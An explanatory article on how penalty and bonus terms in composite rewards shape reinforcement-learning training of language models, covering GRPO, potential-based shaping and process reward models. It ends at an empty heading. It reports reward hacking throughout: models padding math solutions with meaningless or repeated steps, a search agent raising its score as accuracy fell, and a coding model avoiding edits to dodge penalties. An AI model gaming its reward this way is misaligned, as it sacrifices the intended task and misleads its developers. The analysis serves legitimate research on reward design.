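# Penalty and bonus terms in the rewards of language models, and how they change what training optimises

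## How several rewards become one number

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions with high rewards more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers.

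The reward used to train a language model usually combines several measurements. A developer who wants working code may also want short answers, readable comments and no deleted files, but the training algorithm needs one number per output. Developers usually multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Terms that lower the total are called penalties, and those that raise it are called bonuses. The choice of terms and weights determines which behaviour scores highest, and sometimes this is behaviour the developer did not want.

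### From prompt to update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how developers train a model with reward signals. They give the model a prompt, rate its responses with these signals, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The model learns from the ratings alone and never receives a corrected answer.

Before writing each token, which is a word or piece of a word, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The prompt plus the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and one complete response is an episode. The policy, written π, is the model itself, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a coding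 agent, a model that can read files and run commands, an episode runs from the request through the commands and their results to the final code.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The textbook definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but nearly all training of language models leaves the factor at 1, according to Yang and colleagues. Many set-ups also pay nothing until the output is complete, and the return is then just the final reward R. Training pushes up the expected return,

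J(π) = E[R],

which is the average over prompts and over the outputs that π produces for them.

A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows what other attempts scored. The update therefore uses the advantage, the amount by which an output beat some baseline. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, the update moves the model's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(output | prompt) × (R − baseline).

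The first factor is the parameter change that would make this output more likely. The second is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size sets how far the parameters move. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained a model on medical exam questions this way and had a second network learn the baseline.

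With larger models a learned baseline gets expensive, because the second network is typically about as big as the first. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced it with a comparison inside a group. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples G outputs for the same prompt, scores them r_1 to r_G, and gives output i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

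where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 16. Suppose four attempts at a task earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

### Why designers add terms

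If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, no attempt has an advantage, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is normal on hard tasks. An agent that solves a task once in a thousand attempts will fail all 16 attempts of a group about 98% of the time. A small reward for partial progress, or for code that at least parses, lets the algorithm tell failed attempts apart. In the experiments in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), rewards for format and syntax rose fast and provided a steady signal, while the reward from unit tests (automatic checks that the code works) stayed low and noisy. According to the study, without careful weighting the easy terms can outweigh the tests, and the total then rises while correctness hardly improves.

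Designers add other terms because the task reward leaves out something they care about. Tests don't measure how many tokens and tool calls the agent used, so designers penalise their use. An agent can pass every test and still have deleted a folder elsewhere on the machine, so they add a safety penalty. People also have to work with the result, so the Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, rewarded its coding model for style and communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. The team monitored the model during training and occasionally added a term when a new habit appeared, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

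### The formula

With one penalty and one bonus, the composite reward is

R = r_task − λc + βb.

Here r_task is the task reward, c measures what the penalty discourages, b measures what the bonus encourages, and the designers choose the weights λ (lambda) and β (beta). For a coding agent, r_task could be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The quantity c could be 1 if the agent took a forbidden action, such as deleting files outside the project, and b could be a score from 0 to 1 for how much the attempt differs from approaches the agent has already tried.

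The weights set how much each term counts relative to the others. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, one episode with a forbidden action cancels the reward from one success. With a novelty weight of β = 0.1, ten completely novel episodes add as much reward as one solved task.

Yang and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as the usual way to combine rewards, although older research on reinforcement learning offers methods that handle several objectives without merging them. Tarek and Beheshti took a weighted score for the correct answer and subtracted two weighted penalties, one for giving the answer without reasoning and one for writing too much text outside the section reserved for reasoning. DeepSeek-AI trained its first reasoning model on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. For the successor, it added a bonus equal to the share of words in the reasoning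 that were in the target language. The training library documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* accepts several reward functions and trains on their weighted sum.

Combining rewards into one number loses information, because different kinds of attempt can get the same score. With λ = 1 and no bonus, an attempt that passes the tests by taking a forbidden action scores 0, the same as one that fails without taking any. *GDPO* attributes stalled training to ties of this kind. The Cursor Research Team dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation because, when every attempt in a group is equally correct, the division can magnify small differences in behaviour.

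### Three policies and two weights

Suppose the coding agent could follow one of three policies. Policy A solves the most tasks but takes a forbidden action in a fifth of its episodes. Policy B solves fewer tasks and takes no forbidden actions. Policy C also takes no forbidden actions, and it keeps trying unusual approaches, most of which fail. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each policy's expected composite reward is its solve rate, minus λ times its violation rate, plus β times its average novelty. The totals here use λ = 1.

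| Policy | Solve rate | Violation rate | Novelty | Total with β = 0.1 | Total with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Agent B scores highest with the small bonus, but agent C scores highest with the larger one, even though it solves the fewest tasks.

The weights at which the winner changes follow from setting two totals equal. Between B and C,

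0.5 + 0.1β = 0.3 + 0.9β, so β = 0.25.

Between A and B with β = 0,

0.6 − 0.2λ = 0.5, so λ = 0.5.

A and B have the same novelty, so this second threshold holds for any β. When λ is below 0.5, breaking rules raises the total reward, because the extra solved tasks add more than the penalty subtracts.

When β rises from 0.24 to 0.26, the best policy switches and its solve rate drops from 50% to 30%. Yet the best achievable total rises only from 0.524 to 0.534, a change that would be invisible in the noise of a training run. A real model has a continuum of policies available, so its solve rate may fall more smoothly, but the total is no better an indicator of the fall.

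The weights also interact, so neither can be judged safe alone. A and C break even at β = 0.375 − 0.25λ, so a designer who has already set β = 0.3 is close to the break-even point without knowing it. At λ = 0.2, A has the highest reward, 0.59. If the designer doubles λ to 0.4 to make the agent safer, A falls to 0.55 and C becomes the highest at 0.57. Switching from A to C eliminates the violations, as intended, but also halves the number of solved tasks. B, the policy the designer presumably had in mind, comes last with 0.53.

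### The trained objective and the intended goal

The arithmetic does not determine which of the three policies is desirable. The trained objective is the expected composite reward, which the algorithm increases. The intended goal is what the designers want from the model, and the composite reward only approximates it.

Designers may intend to trade some task reward for another property. At λ = 1, training favours B over A because B avoids the violations, even though its solve rate is ten points lower. The language bonus in DeepSeek-R1 had a similar but milder effect. In DeepSeek-AI's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning drifted into a mix of languages without the bonus, while with it the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores held and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek-AI kept the bonus because people find the output easier to read.

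If the designers wanted novelty only as a way to find more solutions, policy C is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring higher on the trained objective while doing worse, or no better, on the intended goal. C scores higher than B on the trained objective but does worse at finding solutions.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea in formal terms. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

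J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if a change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. They proved that when all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Nearly every term added to a task reward therefore makes it possible for the total to rise while the task reward falls. This doesn't mean that training will produce such a change, or that the fall will be large.

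*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy counts as hacking only when its true reward ends up below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. Whether C is a hack then depends on the starting model. C is a hack if that model solved 35% of tasks, but an improvement if it solved 20%, even though training passed over a policy that solves 50%. Comparing with the starting model is sensible when deciding whether to ship a model, but it would miss most of the damage that a badly weighted bonus can do.

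*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training small models on one or a few graphics processors, shows what such damage looks like in a training log. One model answered questions by searching a text collection. Its reward was a measure of overlap between its answer and the correct one, plus a bonus for answers grounded in the retrieved passages, minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Around step 500, the model got about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50 and grounding was near 88%, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had dropped to about 19.9%. At step 1302, the run collapsed into overlong outputs. Verma suspected truncation and doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again.

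Verma attributes the hacking to adding the terms together, because the model received each added term whether or not its answer was right and could raise its score on the easy terms while neglecting correctness. The fix was to multiply all the added terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows with correctness, and Verma reports that the hacking then stopped. Two checkpoints of one run are enough to show that score and accuracy diverged, but they are weaker evidence for this explanation, since a run heading for collapse can lose accuracy for other reasons. The fix also removes penalties along with bonuses when the answer is wrong. This matters little for a search agent but a lot elsewhere, because a safety penalty multiplied by the same factor would not penalise forbidden actions in any failed attempt.

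A model can also game penalties by doing less. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a version of Cursor's coding model whose reward came partly from the edits it made. The model drifted towards asking the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if the developers had not spotted the trend and changed the reward. The three-policy example has the same problem. An agent that does nothing scores 0, while policy A, with no bonus and λ above 3, scores below 0 despite the tasks it solves.

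### A limit on what an added term can cost

One can say in advance how much task reward a composite reward puts at risk, provided the added terms have a limited range. Write T(π) for a policy's expected task reward per episode and X(π) for its expected auxiliary total, meaning the sum of all weighted penalties and bonuses. Suppose X(π) stays within a range of width W for every possible policy. Let P be the policy with the highest composite reward and Q the policy with the highest task reward. Since P is best on the composite,

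T(P) + X(P) ≥ T(Q) + X(Q).

Rearranging gives

T(Q) − T(P) ≤ X(P) − X(Q) ≤ W.

The best policy for the composite reward therefore loses at most W of task reward. Training seldom finds the exact best policy, but if it stops within ε of the highest composite reward, the loss is at most W + ε by the same steps.

For the coding agent, c and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the auxiliary total lies between −λ and β, and W = λ + β. With a novelty bonus of weight 0.1 and no penalty, the best policy can lose at most ten percentage points of solve rate. With λ = 1, the guarantee rules out no possible loss, since the solve rate itself lies between 0 and 1. The middle part of the inequality is often more useful than the end because it needs only the auxiliary totals of two policies. At λ = 1 and β = 0.3, these totals are 0.27 for C and −0.17 for A, which allows a loss of up to 0.44, compared with an actual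 loss of 0.3.

The bound also qualifies Verma's conclusion that changing the weights only replaces one hack with another. For terms with a fixed range, small enough weights cap the loss at the best policy, whatever the form of the sum. But a weight small enough to be harmless may also be too small for the model to learn the intended behaviour.

All of this fails if the agent can collect a bonus without limit. Suppose the designers give a bonus of 0.1 every time the agent starts a new approach, rather than once per episode. An agent that solves the task with its first approach earns 1.1. An agent that starts twelve approaches and finishes none earns 1.2, and one that starts a hundred earns 10. The auxiliary total is unbounded, so no finite W exists, and lowering β only means that the agent has to start more approaches to earn the same bonus. Capping the episode length makes W finite but still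 not useful, because a cap that allows 200 approaches lets the bonus reach 20 times the value of a solved task.

Yang and colleagues describe the best-known example of an agent exploiting a bonus, a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The boat circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race. One remedy is to cap the bonus per episode. Another is to subtract as much reward when the agent loses progress as it earned for making that progress, so that a full circle adds no net reward. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

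## A bonus for progress: the simulated bicycle

An earlier agent went round in circles for reward on a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained it to keep its balance and ride to a goal. The agent had to learn both at once. A beginner that steers at random falls over long before it reaches the goal, so a reward for arrival alone would have taught it almost nothing. Researchers had by then borrowed shaping from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for partial steps towards the desired behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm used this method and gave the agent a bonus for riding towards the goal.

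In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their description of how the agent then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of every circle brought the bicycle closer to the goal and earned the bonus, and the rest carried no penalty. Penalising the agent for riding away removes the gain from circling, and Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the whole task.

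Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, report a similar failure in a football-playing robot. David Andre and Astro Teller, who were training the robot, rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in football. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Ng and colleagues traced such failures to the form of the bonus and worked out which form avoids them.

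### The arithmetic of a lap

Each place has a potential, a number that estimates how promising it is to be there. For example, a yard has potential 0, a bridge 5 and a mill 2, and the agent rides from the yard to the bridge, then to the mill and back to the yard.

| Move | Change in potential | Bonus for gains only | Bonus for gains, charge for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard to bridge | +5 | 5 | 5 |
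| Bridge to mill | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Mill to yard | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Whole lap | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the designers reward only gains in potential, the agent earns 5 per lap indefinitely. As with the bonus for starting new approaches, a smaller weight only means that the agent rides more laps. If the designers also subtract losses, the agent earns 0 per lap, because it finishes each lap at the potential where it started.

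Klassen adds a task reward. A bicycle moves along a row of positions that leads to a goal. Each ordinary step earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designers then add a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, so a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. A step forward followed by a step back therefore earns 1 in total. However large the reward at the goal, the agent can always increase its total by taking another such pair of steps first, so it never has a reason to finish. If a step back also subtracts 3, the pair earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

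A discount factor makes the total reward from circling finite, but that total can still exceed the reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, endless laps of yard, bridge and mill under the gains-only bonus are worth 5 / (1 − 0.99³), or about 168, which is more than an immediate reward of 100. With γ = 0.9 they are worth about 18, so circling beats a goal worth 100 only if the goal is far away.

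### The shaping theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before a step, s′ the state after it, Φ (phi) the potential and γ the discount factor. Any policy that is optimal for the task reward plus F is also optimal for the task reward alone, and the reverse holds too. The designers can choose Φ freely, provided it depends only on the state. A poor guess about which states are promising does not alter which policy is best.

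The proof adds up the bonus over an episode that passes through states s_0, s_1, and so on to s_T. The discounted sum begins

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s_1) and the second −γΦ(s_1), so these cancel. The same happens to the potential of every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

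γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then the first of these terms shrinks to nothing. If the task ends, the designers make the term vanish by setting the potential of every end state to 0. Either way the whole bonus comes to −Φ(s_0). Writing J(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, and J′(π) for its expected return with the bonus included,

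J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s_0)].

The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount.

This result is stronger than the theorem. The bonus preserves the order of all policies, including the bad ones, and a policy that comes within 0.01 of the best score with the bonus also comes within 0.01 without it. In the earlier bound on how much an added term can lower the task score, the width W is zero. The task reward and the shaped reward are therefore not hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

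The γ in the formula is easy to leave out. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 but the designers use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus. The discounted sum of the bonuses for a lap from the yard is then 5 − 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.68, because the gain comes first and discounting shrinks the later losses. With γ included, the three bonuses are 4.5, −3.2 and −2, and their discounted sum is 0.

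### When nobody knows the environment

Ng and colleagues also showed that a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy score best, unless the designers know more about the environment. The exceptions are harmless changes, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

An example without discounting shows why. The gains-only bonus gives 2 for riding straight from the yard to the mill and 5 for riding there by way of the bridge. If the direct route earns 1 more unit of task reward, the detour still has the higher total and becomes the best policy. If the bonus also subtracts losses, it gives 2 for both routes, and the direct route remains the best.

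The same argument applies to other bonuses. If the total bonus for a route depends only on where the route starts and ends, the bonus is a change in some potential. Otherwise, at least two routes between the same places earn different total bonuses. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot rule out that the task reward favours the route with the smaller bonus by less than the difference in bonuses, in which case adding the bonus makes the worse route score higher.

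A designer who knows the environment has more freedom in choosing terms. In the three-policy example, the novelty bonus of weight 0.1 is not potential-based, but with a penalty weight of 1, policy B ranked first with or without the bonus. A term that fails the theorem's test has no general guarantee, but whether it does damage depends on the policies available and how much task reward separates them.

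### Endings and slow learning

The condition on end states can decide which policy gets the most reward. Suppose an episode starts at the yard and ends at either the bridge or the mill. The task reward is 1 for ending at the mill and 0 for ending at the bridge, and there is no discounting. If the potentials stay at 5 for the bridge and 2 for the mill when the episode ends, the total reward is 5 for the bridge and 3 for the mill, so the agent learns to end at the wrong place. If the potential drops to 0 at the end, the agent loses the 5 or 2 it gained on arrival, and the totals are 0 for the bridge and 1 for the mill, the same as the task rewards.

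In Klassen's bicycle example, the goal keeps a potential of 9. This is harmless because the goal is the only end state, so every policy that finishes receives the same 9. If a task can end in several ways, all the end states need the same potential. With discounting, that potential must be 0, because the agent could otherwise gain by reaching a positive potential sooner or a negative one later.

The theorem also concerns which policies are best, but a training run of limited length may not find any of them, and the choice of potential strongly affects whether it does. The ideal potential Φ(s) is the return that the best policy can expect from state s. The average shaped reward for a step is then 0 if the step is the best one available and negative otherwise, so the agent can tell good moves from bad without looking further ahead. Anyone who knew these values would already have solved the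 task, but a rough estimate may be enough.

Klassen describes two such estimates from the experiments in the 1999 paper. In one, an agent crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per move, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential is minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward for the remaining moves. In the other, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If t is the estimated length of the whole trip and n is the number of flags collected, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. The state records which flags the agent already has, so the agent cannot earn that increase twice for the same flag.

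Wiewiora (2003) explained what such a potential does during learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The proof uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves this entry part of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

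Take one learner that receives the shaping bonus and another that doesn't, but whose entries all start higher by Φ(s). Write Q for the shaped learner's table. For both learners the gap is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the task reward and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The two potential terms come from the bonus for the shaped learner, and from the higher starting entries for the other. Given the same experience, both tables therefore change by the same amounts at every step. The extra Φ(s) is equal for all actions in a state, so the two learners also choose actions alike, as long as they choose by the differences between Q-values. Nearly all the usual rules do. Wiewiora extended the result to the Sarsa family, to which the bicycle's algorithm belongs.

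Shaping of this kind thus works as a first guess that experience gradually corrects, and a bad guess can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora points to earlier results on tasks where an agent must find a goal. The time before the agent first finds the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its starting values are below the true ones, but it grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. Both agents have the same optimal policy, but the pessimistic one may not find the goal before training ends.

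### Language-model agents

For a coding agent, the potential could be the share of tests that its code currently passes. With a simple bonus for every newly passing test, the agent could gain extra reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. With a potential, the agent loses as much reward for breaking the test as it gains for repairing it. When the agent submits its work, the potential drops to 0, which takes back the reward it gained for progress along the way.

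Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, proved a version of the theorem for agents of this type. They studied the harness, the software around a language model that controls when it retrieves information, calls a tool, drafts, checks, revises or submits. They trained a separate controller to choose among these operations and left the language model unchanged. An episode has at most H steps, and the potential Φ_t may differ from one step to the next, provided that Φ_H = 0. By the same telescoping sum, every policy's shaped score equals its task score minus a constant.

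They also gave a counterexample for bonuses that reward a type of action. An agent has one move, and earns a task reward of 1 for submitting or 0 for checking. A bonus larger than 1 for checking makes checking the best policy. That bonus is implausibly large, but much smaller ones can have the same effect when the task rewards are closer together. If an unnecessary check used up part of the budget and lowered the task reward from 1 to 0.95, any bonus above 0.05 would make the check worthwhile.

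Yi and Song therefore trained their controller on the final task score alone. The controller still learned to check more often. Across six kinds of task, the number of episodes with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. Making the original harness check every time changed accuracy by −2.3 to +0.3 percentage points in eight settings, whereas the trained controller changed it by −1.3 to +18.2 points. This suggests that the benefit came from choosing when to check and what else to do.

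Yi and Song did not train a controller with a bonus for checking, so their results show that more checking can emerge without one, but not how much harm such a bonus would have done. The coding result, a gain of 10 points, is harder to interpret than the others because the scoring gave credit for testing and checking as well as for the state of the code. The task score may therefore have included part of the bonus that they had kept out of the reward formula.

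They set every potential to zero, and lost nothing by it because of how their algorithm works. The algorithm scores each episode as a whole, subtracts the average score of other episodes on the same task, and applies the result to every decision in the episode. If the episodes start from the same state, proper shaping would lower all their scores by the same Φ_0(s_0), and the subtraction would cancel it. The same is true of GRPO when it gives each response a single reward. All responses in a group share a prompt, so shaping shifts every reward and the group's mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, which means the advantages stay the same.

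One can test a claim of invariance for a bonus on whole responses by checking whether the bonus changes the advantages in GRPO by more than a common scale factor. If it does, it cannot be potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the end.

### A claim that fails at the last token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim invariance for a bonus of this type. They trained a reward model to judge how well a language model reasons, including whether it avoids needless branches, stays on the problem and makes valid steps. The training data were pairs of reasoning traces that had both reached the correct answer, with another language model judging which was better. They then used GRPO with the reward

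R = r_v × (1 − α + αq).

Here r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the reasoning score mapped to the range 0 to 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. The reward for Verma's search agent used the same kind of multiplication to stop wrong answers from receiving bonuses.

According to their theorem, this reward has the same set of optimal policies as r_v alone. For the proof, they define the potential of a partly written response as its reasoning score if the final answer is correct, and as 0 otherwise. The bonuses for each step add up to the potential of the finished response minus that of the prompt, because the intermediate terms cancel. They set the prompt's potential to 0, so the total bonus is the potential of the finished response.

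The shaping theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the end of the episode, so that only the starting potential remains, which no policy can affect. Here the starting potential is 0 instead, and the remaining end potential depends on everything the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues repeat the standard argument that shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, but that argument must also hold at the end of the episode. No further reward is available there, with or without shaping, so the final state's value is 0 in both cases and its potential must be 0 as well.

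Another defect of their potential is that it depends on whether the final answer is correct, which a half-written response does not yet determine. The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state.

Comparing two policies is enough to refute the claim. Both always answer correctly, but one produces untidy reasoning and gets q = 0.2, while the other gets q = 0.9. Both are optimal under r_v, with a reward of 1. The combined reward gives them 0.84 and 0.98, so the untidy policy is no longer optimal.

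If a model can always answer every prompt correctly, the best policy under the combined reward does so, since any correct answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one earns nothing. The bonus then only selects among correct policies. But models can rarely do this, and the bonus can then favour a less accurate policy. Suppose the untidy policy is right 90% of the time and the tidy one 80%. The untidy policy earns an average of 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756 and the tidy one 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. The multiplication limits the loss of accuracy. The combined reward always lies between 0.8 × r_v and r_v, so the best policy under it keeps at least 80% of the highest accuracy available.

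In the experiments, the bonus raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with training on r_v alone, from 32.5% to 35.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 44.0% to 46.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and from 20.4% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy over five science and general reasoning benchmarks rose by 2.1 to 3.9 points. These gains are evidence that the bonus is useful, but they do not support the theorem, because a bonus that met the end condition would have cancelled out of every group and had no effect on training.

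Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences among correct responses. When every answer in a group is correct, r_v is the same for all of them, but the reasoning score still separates good responses from mediocre ones. An invariant term could not do this, because responses with equal task rewards would still have equal totals.

Potential-based shaping can help an algorithm that credits each step separately. Without discounting, the reward remaining after a state is the final task reward minus that state's potential, so the potential serves as a baseline for judging the next step. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, could supply this potential, but designers can also add its scores directly to the reward.

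## Bonuses for each step of a mathematical solution

A model solving a mathematics problem writes a series of reasoning steps and then an answer. If training rewards only correct answers, a failed solution with nine sound steps and one slip in arithmetic gets the same reward as one that was nonsense throughout. A process reward model gives more detailed feedback. It is a separate network that reads the problem and the solution so far, and estimates whether the latest step is useful or correct, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it. Developers first used such models mainly to pick the best of several finished solutions. Adding the scores to the training reward was an obvious next step:

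R = w × r_task + α(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_K).

Here r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p_k is the score of step k, between 0 and 1, K is the number of steps, and w and α are weights.

### Summed step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this sum with w = 5 and α = 1 in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which has a learned baseline, and penalised drift from the starting model. To label steps for the process reward model, they had a language model continue each partial solution eight times and marked its last step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

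On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the starting model solved 24.9% of the problems. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When the reward also included the sum of the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training data and kept falling in later passes.

The model had learned to write more steps. In one example, it began a problem about a number sequence with five sensible steps, which the process reward model scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. These scores were low but still positive, so each step raised the total. At 0.13 per step, 39 meaningless steps would earn more than the 5 given for a correct answer. The whole solution earned 146.42.

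Repeating a good step raises the summed reward even more. Gao and colleagues copied a middle step of a correct solution several times and found that the summed reward rose well above that of the original. This is probably because their labelling method counts a step as correct if the right answer is still reachable after it, whether or not the step brought the solution any closer to that answer. An exact copy of a correct step therefore also counts as correct.

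Rescaling the step scores to a standard mean and spread delayed the drop in accuracy but did not prevent it. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after the second pass to 12.4% after the fifth.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and removes anything above zero:

r_k = min(p_k − η, 0).

A good step earns nothing and a poor step costs something. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

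r_k = p_k − p_(k+1) for k < K − 1,
r_(K−1) = p_(K−1),
r_K = 0.

The last step gets no step reward because the answer check already covers it. The differences add up to p_1 however long the solution is, because every score except the first cancels.

For example, a correct solution might have four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model might then insert ten extra copies of the second step, each also scoring 0.9. The threshold is 0.8, and the weights are those of the experiment.

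| Rule | Original, correct | Ten extra copies, correct | Ten extra copies, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 8.4 | 17.4 | 12.4 |
| Clip | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.9 |

Under the plain sum, the copies add 9 points, so a padded wrong solution beats a concise correct one. Under Clip, each copy adds 0, and only the step scoring 0.7 has an effect, lowering the total by 0.1. Under Delta, neighbouring copies have equal scores, so the differences between them are 0.

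Averaging the scores would not have solved the problem. In this example, the copies raise the average from 0.85 to 0.89 because they reduce the weak step's share of it. Gao and colleagues also found that dividing by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed amount per step, could still give some repetitive solutions a higher reward than the correct original.

Clip works because its term is never positive, so extra steps cannot add reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that run commands. One of its process checks looks for repeated attempts to fix and retry, which an agent could satisfy by running the same test several times. *Lean4AgenticRL* addresses this by scoring each tool call separately, with −1 for patterns such as consecutive repetition and 0 otherwise. As with other penalties, a model can avoid Clip's by doing less, because each step is another chance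 to lose reward.

### Whether Delta is potential-based shaping

Delta's differences cancel as they do in the shaping theorem, but Delta lacks the theorem's guarantee. Proper shaping, which *TACO* (2026) applies to a model that uses tools, lowers the value of every possible next step by the same Φ(s), so it cannot change how the steps rank.

Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta the return from any step before the last is

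αp_k + the reward for a correct answer.

The score p_k belongs to the step the model is choosing, so if two steps are equally likely to lead to the right answer, the one the process reward model scores higher still gets more credit. Delta is therefore a bounded bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar point about a bonus for reaching a milestone once, which cannot accumulate but can still change which course of action scores best.

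The total step reward under Delta is p_1, but the scores of later steps also affect training. PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. Because Delta subtracts p_(k+1) from the reward for step k, the later scores cancel when the step rewards from step k onward are added up, leaving p_k. The update is therefore the same as if every step received its own plain score and no credit for the scores of later steps.

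This leaves a small incentive to delay the answer. Suppose the model could either finish now or first write one more harmless step, and the answer will be correct either way. Finishing now has a return of 5, while writing the extra step has a return of 5 plus that step's score. The same comparison applies after the extra step. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because a clipped score is never above 0.

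The results are compatible with this account but too close together to confirm it. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, against 30.6% for the answer reward alone. The combination solved 43 more of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems than the answer reward alone, which could be chance. The pattern across models is better evidence. Gao and colleagues trained six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with and without the combined repair. When the models sampled their answers at random, the step scores raised MATH accuracy for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. When the models always chose the most probable token, accuracy rose for five and fell for one. The repaired bonus probably helped, but the gains are far smaller than the loss from the unrepaired one.

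### Scoring a solution by its worst step

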